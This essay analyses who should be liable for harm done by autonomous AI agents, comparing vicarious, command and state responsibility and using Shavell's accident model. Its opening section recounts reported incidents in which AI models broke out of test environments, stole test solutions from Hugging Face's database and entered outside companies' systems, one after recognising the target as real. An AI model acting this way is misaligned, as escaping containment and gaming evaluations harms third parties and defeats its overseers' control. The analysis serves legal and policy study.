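# State, Command and Corporate Responsibility as Models for Liability for Frontier AI Harms

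## Harm by autonomous AI and the three doctrines

Liability is the legal duty to answer for harm by paying for it, repairing it or accepting punishment. Usually the person who did the damage is liable, but under some long-established rules a company answers for its employees, a military commander for troops, and a state for its soldiers and officials. Lawyers now have to work out whether rules of this kind can cover AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions with little or no human approval of each step. When an AI agent does harm that nobody ordered, the main candidates for liability are the developer, which trained the model, and the deployer, which uses it in its own service or operations. They may be the same company.

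### Two disclosures in July 2026

Hugging Face runs a platform where other organisations publish AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI models belonging to OpenAI broke into its systems. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the attack to 9–13 July and counts about 17,600 actions, most of which achieved nothing.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the models were its own. It had been testing internally how well they could find and exploit software weaknesses, in an environment with no direct internet access. The models got out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and took them from its production database. The test prompts told the models to carry out attacks, but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had also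 reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks and left off the filters that guard its public products, to measure the most the models could do. The Record reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of 141,006 test runs its Claude models had entered the real systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed. The models had been given a standard security exercise in which they had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding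 between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment. As at OpenAI, the usual filters and monitoring were off, though these models had kept their safety training. In the worst of the three cases, a model extracted credentials and reached several hundred rows of a company's live data. It continued after identifying the target as real in its written reasoning, whereas a newer model stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

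The two cases are less alike legally than they look. OpenAI had built a barrier, and its models defeated it. Anthropic's barrier was missing because of an ordinary human mistake, and Anthropic itself classes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of model alignment. Any of Anthropic's three victims could point to that mistake in a claim, while Hugging Face would have to argue that relying on the barrier was itself careless.

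### What a claimant or a prosecutor has to show

That argument would normally go to a civil court, where the injured party sues for damages, money meant to put it back where it would have been without the harm. It has to prove its case only as more likely than not. In a criminal case the state prosecutes, the standard of proof is far higher, and a conviction leads to a fine or prison. Most serious crimes also require a guilty state of mind, such as intent or recklessness. The same event can lead to both kinds of case. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, see possible civil and criminal exposure for companies in the position of OpenAI and Anthropic, although no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system carried out the intrusion.

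Most civil claims over accidents are for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, did less than a reasonable person would have done, and so caused a foreseeable kind of loss. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites the standard American statement of the duty, under which anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm must use reasonable care. A copied database is not obviously physical harm, so OpenAI could dispute that it owed a duty of care.

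Strict liability makes defendants liable for harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. A firm that blasts rock, for example, must pay for a neighbour's cracked wall however carefully it laid the charge. Sellers of defective products face a version of the same rule, but it fits the July cases badly because OpenAI's more capable model was a research prototype that it had never sold. Courts could in principle extend strict liability to AI agents, but Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that under current law they probably will not, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove that a company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its model.

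An AI system cannot be a defendant. *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss*, in Solicitors Journal, explains that only a legal person, meaning a human being, a company or another body that the law recognises, can owe a duty, be sued or pay damages. Tort law likewise treats an AI system as an object, according to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025). But unlike a car or a ladder, an AI agent can select a harmful act that no person selected. A mild example is the chatbot that New York City launched to advise small businesses. Farrar's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026) recounts that it told employers they could lawfully take a cut of their workers' tips, although nobody at City Hall had written that advice.

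Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies are involved, because each can blame the others. As *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes, different owners may design, own and run different parts of one system, and none of them determines its behaviour directly. OpenAI trained the models and set the test, JFrog supplied the flawed software, and a customer of the cloud company Modal had left unsecured an entry point that the models used as a base.

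Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, which long predates AI. Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, illustrate it with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had fallen asleep with the doors open, somebody else had failed to check them, and the designers had made mistakes. Each person's share of the blame was hard to work out, but several people were plainly to blame. The more radical claim about AI is that a court could trace every contribution and still find nobody to blame.

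### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named this claim in *The responsibility gap* (2004). A responsibility gap is a case in which an AI system causes harm and no person meets the conditions for being held responsible. Matthias starts from the premise that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual shows who has control. If a candle in normal use burns down the house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

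A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory has no fixed list of behaviours. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so she misses an important meeting, which causes a large financial loss. The building's managers gave no bad command. The manufacturer installed a sound algorithm, but the lift has since changed its own settings, and the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented the result. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control over the lift to be justly held responsible. He argues that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept this responsibility gap.

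Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to war. In his scenario, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and he considers who could be held responsible. The programmers may have been careful and warned the buyer of the risk, and the more autonomous the machine, the weaker the link between their work and its choices. He compares them to parents whose children have left home. The commanding officer took a risk in sending the aircraft, as officers do when they fire long-range artillery. But artillery does not choose its own targets, and at some point it becomes unfair to blame the officer for the machine's choices. Punishing the machine would be pointless, he argues, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

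Matthias says that he mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider in law than it is. Strict liability already does not require control. The blasting firm pays for the cracked wall even though nobody thinks it wicked, and a legislature could make the lift's manufacturer pay on the same basis. Lawmakers can therefore close a gap in financial liability if they want to. Criminal punishment is different because it expresses blame, so Sparrow's worry about condemning an officer for something the officer did not control has real force there.

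Others deny that the gap exists even for blame, or at least that it is common. They argue that human choices always lead to what the machine does. Lauwaert and Oimann give the example of a man with epilepsy who knows that he may have a seizure at the wheel, drives anyway, has one and injures a cyclist. He had no control of the car at the moment of impact, but most people would hold him responsible because he knew the risk and chose to take it. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and the owner of a self-driving car are in the same position. They know what kind of accident could happen, though not when or where.

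The disagreement is clearest in a case both sides use, that of an officer who sends a child soldier into battle. Sparrow argues that the child is too independent for the officer to control and too immature to bear blame, so no one is responsible if civilians die. Lauwaert and Oimann think the officer is obviously responsible. Their view seems better when someone deliberately puts a dangerous and uncontrolled actor into the field, and it is close to how courts already think about recklessness. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest instead that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does.

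In the Hugging Face case, there is plenty of earlier human conduct to examine. Some commentators quoted by Cohen and colleagues called it "a case of human hubris, not rogue AI", because people had decided to turn the safeguards off. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) later reported that the company had earlier indications of trouble. In *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, an expert named Gan told Chan that a developer that gives an AI system a goal and leaves the means open should not be surprised when the system meets the goal in unintended ways.

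Lauwaert and Oimann concede that the upstream reply works only where people could and should have foreseen the kind of harm that followed. Before July 2026, a developer might have argued that it had no reason to expect a model to break out of a closed test to rob a third party. That argument is much weaker now. But models keep gaining abilities that surprise their developers, and each new ability again raises the question of what was foreseeable.

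California's legislature has drawn almost the same line. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not plead that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault. *Acting with AI* (2026) interprets this and similar statutes as a move away from the idea that an autonomous act breaks the chain of human accountability, but notes that they do not settle how to divide responsibility between user, developer and design. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, written in December, Rossini (2026) still finds essential gaps in liability, especially for developers.

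### Three ways to answer for someone else

A claimant who has to prove what a developer should have foreseen faces a long dispute between opposing experts. The law can instead hold a party liable because of its relationship with whoever did the harm. State, command and corporate responsibility are three well-developed doctrines based on that idea.

The most familiar doctrine is vicarious liability, which makes one party liable for another's wrong because of their relationship, even if the first party was not at fault. Suppose a delivery driver, hurrying to finish a round, runs a red light and hits a cyclist. The driver is liable for negligence, and so is the delivery company, even if it hired carefully, trained the driver well and forbade speeding. If the driver had instead borrowed the van on a Sunday to visit a friend, the company would normally not be liable, because the trip was not part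 of the job.

Command responsibility, also called superior responsibility, is a form of individual criminal liability. Suppose a general learns that his troops are killing prisoners and does nothing. Even if he did not order or take part in the killings, he is guilty if he had effective control over the troops, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish their crimes. The doctrine also covers commanders who should have known about the crimes. But liability requires a failure by the commander himself, so a general who took every reasonable step is not guilty.

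State responsibility is the set of rules on when a state has broken international law and what it then owes. The United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) require that the conduct be attributable to the state and that it breach one of the state's international obligations. Attribution means legally treating one actor's conduct as the conduct of another, and for soldiers it is nearly automatic. If a patrol crosses a border and burns a village, the neighbouring government can hold the patrol's state responsible without finding out which soldier lit the fire. The 2001 Articles extend attribution even to soldiers who exceed their authority or disobey instructions, provided that they were acting as soldiers. If a gang of smugglers burns the village instead, their state is responsible only in special circumstances, for instance if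 it directed them or did not make reasonable efforts to stop them.

Applying one of these doctrines to an AI agent requires settling five questions on which existing law differs considerably.

| | Vicarious liability | Command responsibility | State responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers? | The employer | The commander, as an individual | The state |
| For whose conduct? | An employee doing the job | Subordinates whom the commander could have stopped or punished | Soldiers, officials and other state bodies; private actors in special cases |
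| With what fault? | None by the employer, but the employee must have committed a wrong | Knew or should have known, and failed to act; the subordinates must have committed a crime | No general requirement of fault; the breached obligation may contain one |
| With what remedy? | Damages | Prison | Ending the breach and making reparation, often in money |
| Before which court? | A national civil court | A national, military or international criminal court | An international court, if both states accept its jurisdiction |

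The fault requirement is hard to apply to AI. An employer's liability depends on a wrong by the employee, and a commander's on a crime by the troops, but as the law stands, only a person can commit either. If a court treated OpenAI's models as employees, it would find no one who could have been negligent. State responsibility is easier to apply here because it depends on whose conduct it was and which obligation that conduct breached. Farrar reports that Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard avoid the difficulty by starting from medieval English animal law. They would treat a risky AI system with an identifiable owner much as that law treated a dangerous dog, whose owner was liable even though no one thought the dog had breached a duty of care.

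## How the prospect of liability changes spending on safety

A dog owner who must pay for every bite has a reason to buy a stronger lead. Economists who study liability focus mostly on this effect, because compensation comes after the harm, while the expectation of having to pay can prevent it. Their standard model of accidents uses simple arithmetic and gives a common measure for comparing doctrines as different as an employer's liability and a state's.

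### The accident model

The Harvard economist Steven Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, used the model to compare the two main rules of liability. A company spends an amount x on care, which covers anything that makes an accident less likely, such as testing a model or isolating it from the internet. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as spending rises, though each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. If the accident happens, it does harm of size H. Society bears the cost of the care plus the expected harm, which is the harm multiplied by its probability. The best level of spending is the one that minimises

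x + p(x)H

At the efficient level of care, the last dollar spent on safety prevents one dollar of expected harm. Some accidents still happen because preventing them would cost more than it would save.

A company that never had to pay for harm to outsiders would ignore the expected harm, p(x)H, and spend nothing on care unless it feared for its reputation. Under strict liability it pays H whenever it causes an accident, so its own costs match society's, x + p(x)H. It then chooses the best level of care out of self-interest, and no official has to work out what that level is. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, credits a 1973 article by Brown with the first proof of this result. Brown also proved that a negligence rule leads to the same level of care if courts set the standard correctly.

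In practice a company may escape a claim or run out of money. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, added both possibilities. With a small change that lets damages differ from harm, a strictly liable company in that model minimises

x + p(x) · q · min(D, A)

Here q is the chance of being held liable, D is the damages, and A is the company's assets plus its insurance. The most anyone can collect is min(D, A), the smaller of the two, even if a court orders the company to pay more.

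The model assumes that the company can estimate p(x) and that it weighs risks purely by their expected cost. The first assumption is doubtful for frontier AI because there is no long record of accidents from which to calculate a rate. A company that underestimates the danger will spend too little on safety even if it expects to pay for all the harm it causes.

### One accident under two rules

Suppose a developer's AI agent could cause an accident costing other people $10 billion (the figures are invented). For $50 million a year, the developer can isolate and monitor its systems properly, which cuts the yearly probability of the accident from 1% to 0.2%. Expected harm falls from $100 million a year to $20 million. Society avoids $80 million in expected harm each year at a cost of $50 million, so the developer ought to spend the money.

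Under strict liability, a developer that is sure to be held liable and able to pay in full also spends the $50 million on care, because it keeps the $80 million saving. If q, the chance of being held liable, falls to 0.5, care saves the developer only $40 million, so it doesn't spend the money. Nor does it spend if liability is certain but its assets and insurance, A, total only $4 billion, because care then saves it $32 million. Since care lowers the probability of an accident by 0.8 percentage points, it is worth buying only if the expected payment per accident, q·min(D, A), is at least $6.25 billion ($50 million divided by 0.008). An 80% chance of being held liable or a $7 billion limit on what the developer can pay would not deter spending alone, but together they reduce the expected payment to $5.6 billion, and the developer spends nothing.

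Under negligence, the developer pays only if it took too little care. If courts treat the $50 million programme as due care, a developer that runs it owes nothing, even if harm occurs despite the programme, which has a 0.2% chance of happening. A developer that skips the programme faces a 1% chance of the expected payment. Care becomes worthwhile once that payment reaches $5 billion, because the expected cost of skipping the programme is then $50 million a year, the same as the cost of running it.

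| Situation | Expected payment per accident, q·min(D, A) | Care saves, under strict liability | Care saves, under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain liability, full payment | $10 billion | $80 million | $100 million |
| Break-even for strict liability | $6.25 billion | $50 million | $62.5 million |
| q = 0.5, or break-even for negligence | $5 billion | $40 million | $50 million |
| Certain liability, assets and insurance of $4 billion | $4 billion | $32 million | $40 million |

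Negligence gives developers a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because a careful developer owes nothing. A strictly liable developer still pays for the accidents that care fails to prevent, so care reduces its liability by only four-fifths. More generally, according to Shavell's 2005 survey, a company's assets can fall somewhat below the harm without reducing its care under negligence. Under strict liability, any shortfall reduces care a little, at least when the company can adjust its spending dollar by dollar. This effect doesn't appear in the example because care there comes as a single $50 million package.

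### What negligence needs from a court

A court applying strict liability has to know who caused the harm and how large it was. Under negligence, it must also know what the company did and what due care would have been, which in the model means knowing p(x). Courts' mistakes about due care affect what companies spend. Suppose developers expect courts to accept $10 million of routine tests that barely reduce the risk. A developer will then spend only $10 million, because spending the other $40 million would not lower its liability.

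Courts can also set the standard of care too high. A developer facing the full $10 billion in liability will meet an excessive standard as long as doing so costs less than $70 million a year. If it costs more, the developer is better off spending the sensible $50 million and accepting $20 million in expected damages. If developers cannot predict where a court will set the standard, Shavell's survey finds that they tend to take more care than is worthwhile, to leave a margin for the court's error.

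American courts have a method for setting the standard of care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one at the time, but the court found a breach of duty because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost without it. This reasoning follows the accident model, and it means that a developer cannot defend itself simply by showing that its competitors were equally lax. Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST, may already carry legal weight as evidence of reasonable practice.

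But anyone could look up the price of a radio in 1932, whereas experts in a case about an escaped AI agent would dispute how much a given safeguard reduces the risk. Ryan Calo, who expects American courts to apply negligence to AI, accepts in Axios that carelessness is harder to show while norms of reasonable AI safety practice are still forming. He still thinks the rule can push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

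Product liability only partly avoids this problem. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), "strict" liability for products has drifted towards negligence in cases about a design or a missing warning. In a design case, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design existed, and for an AI model that is much the same dispute about safeguards. Producers are still liable without fault for manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its own design, and *Law Proofing the Future* considers a rule of that kind workable for AI.

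### How much to deploy, and whether to train at all

Besides how much to spend on care, a developer decides how many copies of an AI agent to run, which tasks to give them, and whether to train the model at all. Economists call this the level of activity, and Shavell's 1980 article is best known for showing that negligence and strict liability affect it differently. A driver who always drives carefully is never liable under negligence, so the driver ignores the small risk to pedestrians when deciding whether to make a trip. Under strict liability, the driver would have to pay for any harm caused and would make only the trips that were worth that risk.

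The same thing happens in the running example, where the AI agent imposes $20 million of expected harm on outsiders every year even with proper care. Suppose running it earns the developer $60 million a year before safety costs, and nobody else benefits. Under negligence, the developer pays $50 million for care, keeps $10 million and continues to run the system. Under strict liability, it would also face $20 million in expected damages, so it would shut the system down rather than lose $10 million a year. Shutting down is the right outcome because the system would cost society $70 million a year and produce only $60 million in benefits.

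In principle, a court could ask whether a developer was negligent to train a model in the first place. Shavell suggests that courts rarely ask such questions because they would have to estimate the benefits of the activity as well as its risks. Courts also cannot judge precautions they cannot observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the mirror, and a similar one for AI is how attentively an engineer reads a model's logs. Strict liability encourages such precautions without anyone having to observe them.

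These points favour strict liability most where serious danger remains after reasonable care. American courts use a similar test but also require the activity to be uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, explains this requirement and argues that it is a mistake. The model seems to provide no justification for it, since a danger harms its victims equally whether ten companies create it or ten thousand. AI agents are spreading quickly, so a court that thought them dangerous enough for strict liability might still refuse to impose it because they are common.

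Victims influence accidents too. If strict liability repaid every loss in full, the owners of computer systems would have less reason to secure them. The usual solution is a defence of contributory negligence, under which a careless victim recovers nothing. This gives victims a reason to take care, but no reason to do less of the risky activity. Shavell proved in 1980 that no rule based only on the two sides' care and the harm done can get both sides' activity right, so the law has to choose whose activity matters more. For attacks by AI agents, it seems fairly clearly to be the developer's, because the developer can decide not to run a model, while a hospital cannot sensibly use fewer computers in case a developer loses control of one.

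### Raising damages to make up for missed cases

If a company escapes liability half the time, courts can restore its incentive to take care by doubling the damages when it is held liable. In general, damages of H divided by q make the expected payment equal H. With q at 0.5 and damages of $20 billion, the developer in the example again saves $80 million by taking care. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award damages above the harm if, and only if, the defendant had a significant chance of escaping liability. American law instead bases such awards on how reprehensible the conduct was and how rich the defendant is, which on their view are largely irrelevant to deterrence.

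Their principle would treat AI accidents that look equally serious differently. People will notice if an AI agent shuts down a power grid, so ordinary damages suffice if the company can pay them. But if Anthropic's three victims were typical, two out of three victims of quiet intrusions would not know that they had a claim. Anthropic reported the intrusions itself, however. A developer that does this raises its own chance of being held liable, so under the logic of the multiplier it would not owe the extra damages. A court that multiplied damages for every hidden intrusion, including those the developer had reported, would give developers a reason to stop looking for intrusions.

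The multiplier also cannot make a company pay more than it has. A developer with $10 billion in assets and insurance and a q of 0.5 has an expected payment of $5 billion whether the court orders $10 billion or $20 billion. It would need $12.5 billion in assets and insurance before strict liability made the care worthwhile, or $62.5 billion if q were 0.1. Proposals to punish near misses try to avoid this limit by attaching large penalties to smaller, more frequent events. Courts would also need an estimate of q, but undetected cases leave no record to base one on.

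### Who inside the company feels the payment

The model treats a company as one person who pays for both care and accidents. In reality, different people bear these costs at different times. Polinsky and Shavell observe that when a corporation pays punitive damages, the culpable employees often suffer no extra punishment, and shareholders and customers bear the cost. The same is true of ordinary damages. If a government pays, the money comes from taxpayers.

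In the example, a manager who cancels the $50 million programme improves the year's results by $50 million. The chance of an accident in any year is still only 1%, so over five years in the job the manager has about a 95% chance of seeing no accident. Liability changes the manager's incentives only if the shareholders or the board pass the expected cost on to the manager, for instance through pay that the company can reclaim years later or safety rules that the manager cannot waive. Owners who expect to pay damages have good reason to pass that cost on, but they must first know that the manager is taking the risk. Shavell's 2005 survey mentions criminal liability as another way to deter people who are not deterred by the prospect of paying damages, because the fear of prison does not depend on their assets.

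### Benefits to others, and races between companies

Strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm it causes, even though the developer receives only part of the benefit it creates. Customers often gain more from a product than they pay for it, and other people learn from it or build on it for free. Suppose an AI agent earns its developer $60 million a year, brings others $30 million in benefits, and costs $70 million, including the harm it causes. The agent is worth running because its total benefit is $90 million. Under strict liability, however, the developer would lose $10 million a year and shut it down, whereas under negligence it would keep the agent running.

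In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that AI on the whole fits existing tort law, but that it raises special difficulties when systems are very complex or bring large benefits to outsiders, which he calls benefit externalisation. In *Litigation and Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) also start from firms whose activity is worth more to society than to the firms themselves, and ask whether regulation can usefully supplement lawsuits. If courts make unpredictable mistakes, even careful firms face a risk of being held liable, which may put them off useful activity.

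This is a serious argument about whether to run a system, but a weaker one about how much care to take. Once a developer has decided to run the system, spending the $50 million still prevents $80 million of harm, however many people benefit from the product. The argument also assumes that the neglected benefits are larger than the neglected harms, which people dispute for frontier models. Safety research has outside benefits too, because a developer that finds a better way to contain a model cannot easily stop competitors from copying it. The developer therefore has too little reason to look for one.

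Competition between developers raises another doubt. Kierans and colleagues write that competition encourages companies to race ahead in capabilities at the expense of thorough safety practices. In the model, this race makes care more expensive. Suppose that proper containment delays a release and the developer loses $40 million in business to a competitor, which raises its cost of care to $90 million. Most of the lost customers buy from someone else, so little of the extra $40 million is a loss to society, and the care is still worth having. But under strict liability, care saves the developer only $80 million, so it skips the care even if it is certain to pay in full for the harm. Under negligence, care saves it $100 million, so it takes the care. The pressure eases if the competitor faces the same rule and also has to wait, though a domestic court can do little about a competitor abroad.

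*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows in a formal model that competition can also favour safety. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first chooses how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each agency over the fee for access. The agencies add their own safety training and compete for customers. Accidents cost the agencies money through lost reputation or penalties. Safety spending by the provider and by the agencies makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

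Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, and it ignores their losses when deciding how much to spend. The provider may spend too little, because its safety work benefits every agency but it recovers only part of that benefit through its fees. A provider that could recover only half of an $80 million saving would not spend $50 million to produce it, just as the developer in the example stopped spending when q fell to 0.5. Making the provider liable for accidents leads to similar results in Tsoy's model, because the parties can take the new cost into account when they bargain over fees.

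The result depends on accidents hurting the agencies. Customers who know which chatbots are unsafe can switch to others, but outsiders harmed by somebody else's AI agent have no business to withdraw. Even customers may not help much if they can't tell which companies are safer. In an example from Shavell's 1980 article, diners know how often restaurants in general cause food poisoning but cannot tell which ones are safer. No restaurant can charge more for being cleaner, so without liability none has a reason to be. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and studies only lower-impact errors that more training data can reduce, so the model is a poor guide to a $10 billion accident.

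### Rules that apply before any harm

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes tort liability as America's current default mechanism for governing frontier AI, with courts working out the details case by case unless legislatures step in. This leaves many decisions to judges and juries who have no special knowledge of AI and who see a safeguard only after it has failed. A regulator can require safeguards in advance and check them whether or not anything has gone wrong.

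Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) bases the choice between liability and regulation on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run. His formal model of the same year covers the first three. In that model, each company knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only the average and has to set one standard for everyone, so the standard is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones.

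If a second developer's accident would cost $3 billion instead of $10 billion, the same $50 million of care would prevent only $24 million of harm. Ideally, only the first developer would spend it, for a net gain of $30 million a year. Strict liability produces this result if both developers are sure to pay. A regulation that requires both to spend it costs $100 million and prevents $104 million of harm, a net gain of only $4 million. But if q is 0.5, neither developer spends anything under strict liability, and the regulation does better.

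In Shavell's model, it is generally best to use both regulation and liability when the incentives from liability are weakened, but not too badly. The regulator sets a lower minimum standard than it would without liability, and the threat of liability pushes the more dangerous companies above it. If the probability of being held liable or the companies' assets are low enough, no company exceeds the minimum, so liability has no additional effect. Regulation is unnecessary if liability is certain and every company can pay in full.

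Frontier AI has features of both extremes. Developers know far more than any regulator about their own models, which favours liability. But the harm from the worst accidents could exceed what a company can pay, and for reasons of this kind Shavell thought that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment should be constrained directly. A regulator may also know about a danger common to all companies that no single company knows about. An extension of the model shows that regulation can then correct the companies' shared underestimate of the danger. In July, for instance, a regulator that received every developer's incident reports could have alerted Anthropic without waiting for OpenAI's public announcement.

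Liability can cost less to administer than regulation when accidents are rare. Shavell (2012) notes that courts examine a company's care only if harm occurs, whereas a regulator must also inspect companies that never cause any. But estimates in Shavell's 2005 survey put the administrative cost of lawsuits at a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

Some proposals combine the two systems by offering protection from lawsuits as a reward for approved safety measures. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes schemes in which AI companies would accept outside audits and disclose their practices in return for immunity. (The "net" is a fund that compensates victims regardless of fault.) For the developer in the example, immunity in return for the $50 million programme works just like negligence with a standard published in advance, so the developer no longer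 has to guess what a court will demand. The offer is still worth accepting only if the developer would otherwise expect to pay the same $5 billion. Haykel's account of past cases suggests that companies may not expect to pay that much, which would leave them little reason to spend money on immunity. American courts have typically treated stand-alone software as a service outside the usual rules on products, and makers of self-driving systems avoided liability in most cases until a jury found against Tesla in August 2025.

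## Company liability for AI agents as if they were employees

A software company can often answer a product liability claim by arguing that it sold a service, not a product. That argument does not help when one of its employees carelessly injures someone while working, because vicarious liability does not depend on what the company sold. Several legal scholars therefore want courts to treat AI agents like employees, so that the company behind an agent pays for the harm the agent causes.

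### What a claimant has to establish

American courts often follow the Restatements, summaries of judge-made law published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* covers people who act on behalf of others. Under the rule in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, an employer is liable for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence, trespass or defamation) that employees commit "while acting within the scope of their employment". The claimant must therefore show that an employee committed a tort and that the tort was linked to the job.

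Courts decide whether someone is an employee mainly by how much control the employer has over how they work, so a company that hires an outside plumber is usually not liable for the plumber's mistakes. But vicarious liability does not require an employment contract. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court held the Ministry of Justice vicariously liable after a prisoner working in a prison kitchen dropped a heavy sack on the catering manager.

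Paying for someone's work does not make the payer vicariously liable if the payer has no control over it. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes an American case in which a woman sued a website operator for posting an email that accused her of owning looted paintings. She also sued a business that had paid $8,000 to sponsor the site. The judges agreed that the sponsor was not vicariously liable, because it had no right to control what the operator published. By the same logic, an investor with no right to control an AI company's models would not be vicariously liable for the harm they cause.

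The employee must also have done something wrong. If a delivery driver has an unforeseeable heart attack at the wheel and hits a cyclist, the driver was not careless, so neither the driver nor the delivery company is liable.

### Sailors, wardens and vendettas

Many of the hardest cases concern whether the employee's act was part of the job. The Restatement treats an act as outside the job if it belongs to an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Some courts have gone further.

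In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a seaman came back drunk from shore leave to a Coast Guard ship in a floating dry dock. He turned wheels on the dock wall, which let water into the dock's tanks. The ship slid off its blocks and the dock partly sank. The seaman was not trying to serve the Coast Guard, but Judge Henry Friendly still held the government liable. He reasoned that damage by sailors coming and going was a characteristic risk of keeping a crewed ship in a dock. He added that the government would not have been liable if the man had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking.

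The House of Lords took a similar step in *Lister v Hesley Hall* (2001). The warden of a school boarding house had sexually abused boys in his care, the opposite of what the school's owners employed him to do. The judges still held the owners liable because the abuse was closely connected with his work. The owners had entrusted the boys' care to him, and he committed the abuse while providing it.

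*WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020) shows the limit of that test. Morrisons gave its payroll data to one of its auditors, who bore a grudge over a disciplinary warning, to pass to outside auditors. He did so, but also kept a copy and posted the details of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. Two lower courts held Morrisons liable. The Supreme Court disagreed because the auditor was pursuing a personal vendetta, not his employer's business, and it was not enough that his job had given him the opportunity.

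An AI agent that breaks rules to finish an assigned task is no harder to classify than a driver who speeds to finish a round. The difficult case is an agent that pursues a goal nobody gave it. Suppose a company's bookkeeping system starts copying payroll files to an outside server, and nobody can work out why. The company would cite *Morrison* and argue the copying had nothing to do with the job.

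*Bushey* seems the better comparison. The auditor in *Morrison* had a personal motive, whereas an AI agent has no private life that could give it one. Its goals come from its training, its instructions and the material it reads while working, and companies choose most of these. Unintended goals are therefore a characteristic risk of running AI agents, as drunkenness was of employing sailors. *Lister* also supports liability if the company entrusted the system with the files it copied. An English court would still have to distinguish *Morrison*, perhaps by holding that only a person can have a personal vendetta.

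Treating software as an employee could even help companies in such a case, because an employer is not liable for an employee's unauthorised outing, which lawyers call a "frolic". DeMott, the Restatement's chief drafter, writes that a malfunctioning program is not comparable to an employee on a frolic. The user bears the same legal consequences as for any other faulty tool, even if nobody anticipated the fault. A court that applied the employee rules to software without changing them would also bring in the frolic defence.

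### Why employers pay

Economists justify vicarious liability mainly on the ground that most employees cannot pay for the harm they could do. Suppose a driver with savings of $50,000 could cause an accident costing $2 million. If only the driver were liable, the driver and the company together would stand to lose $50,000, and neither would have a financial reason to worry about the other $1.95 million. Making the company liable gives it a reason to consider the full $2 million when deciding whether to train drivers, check their hours or buy better brakes.

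Lewis Kornhauser (1982) and Alan Sykes (1984) worked out when it matters whether the law holds the employee or the company liable. It would make little difference if employees could pay in full and both sides could bargain easily. Drivers who bore the risk, for example, would demand higher wages, so the company would pay for accidents either way. That reasoning fails when employees have few assets. An AI agent has none (A is zero in the accident model), so liability can affect precautions only through a person or company behind it.

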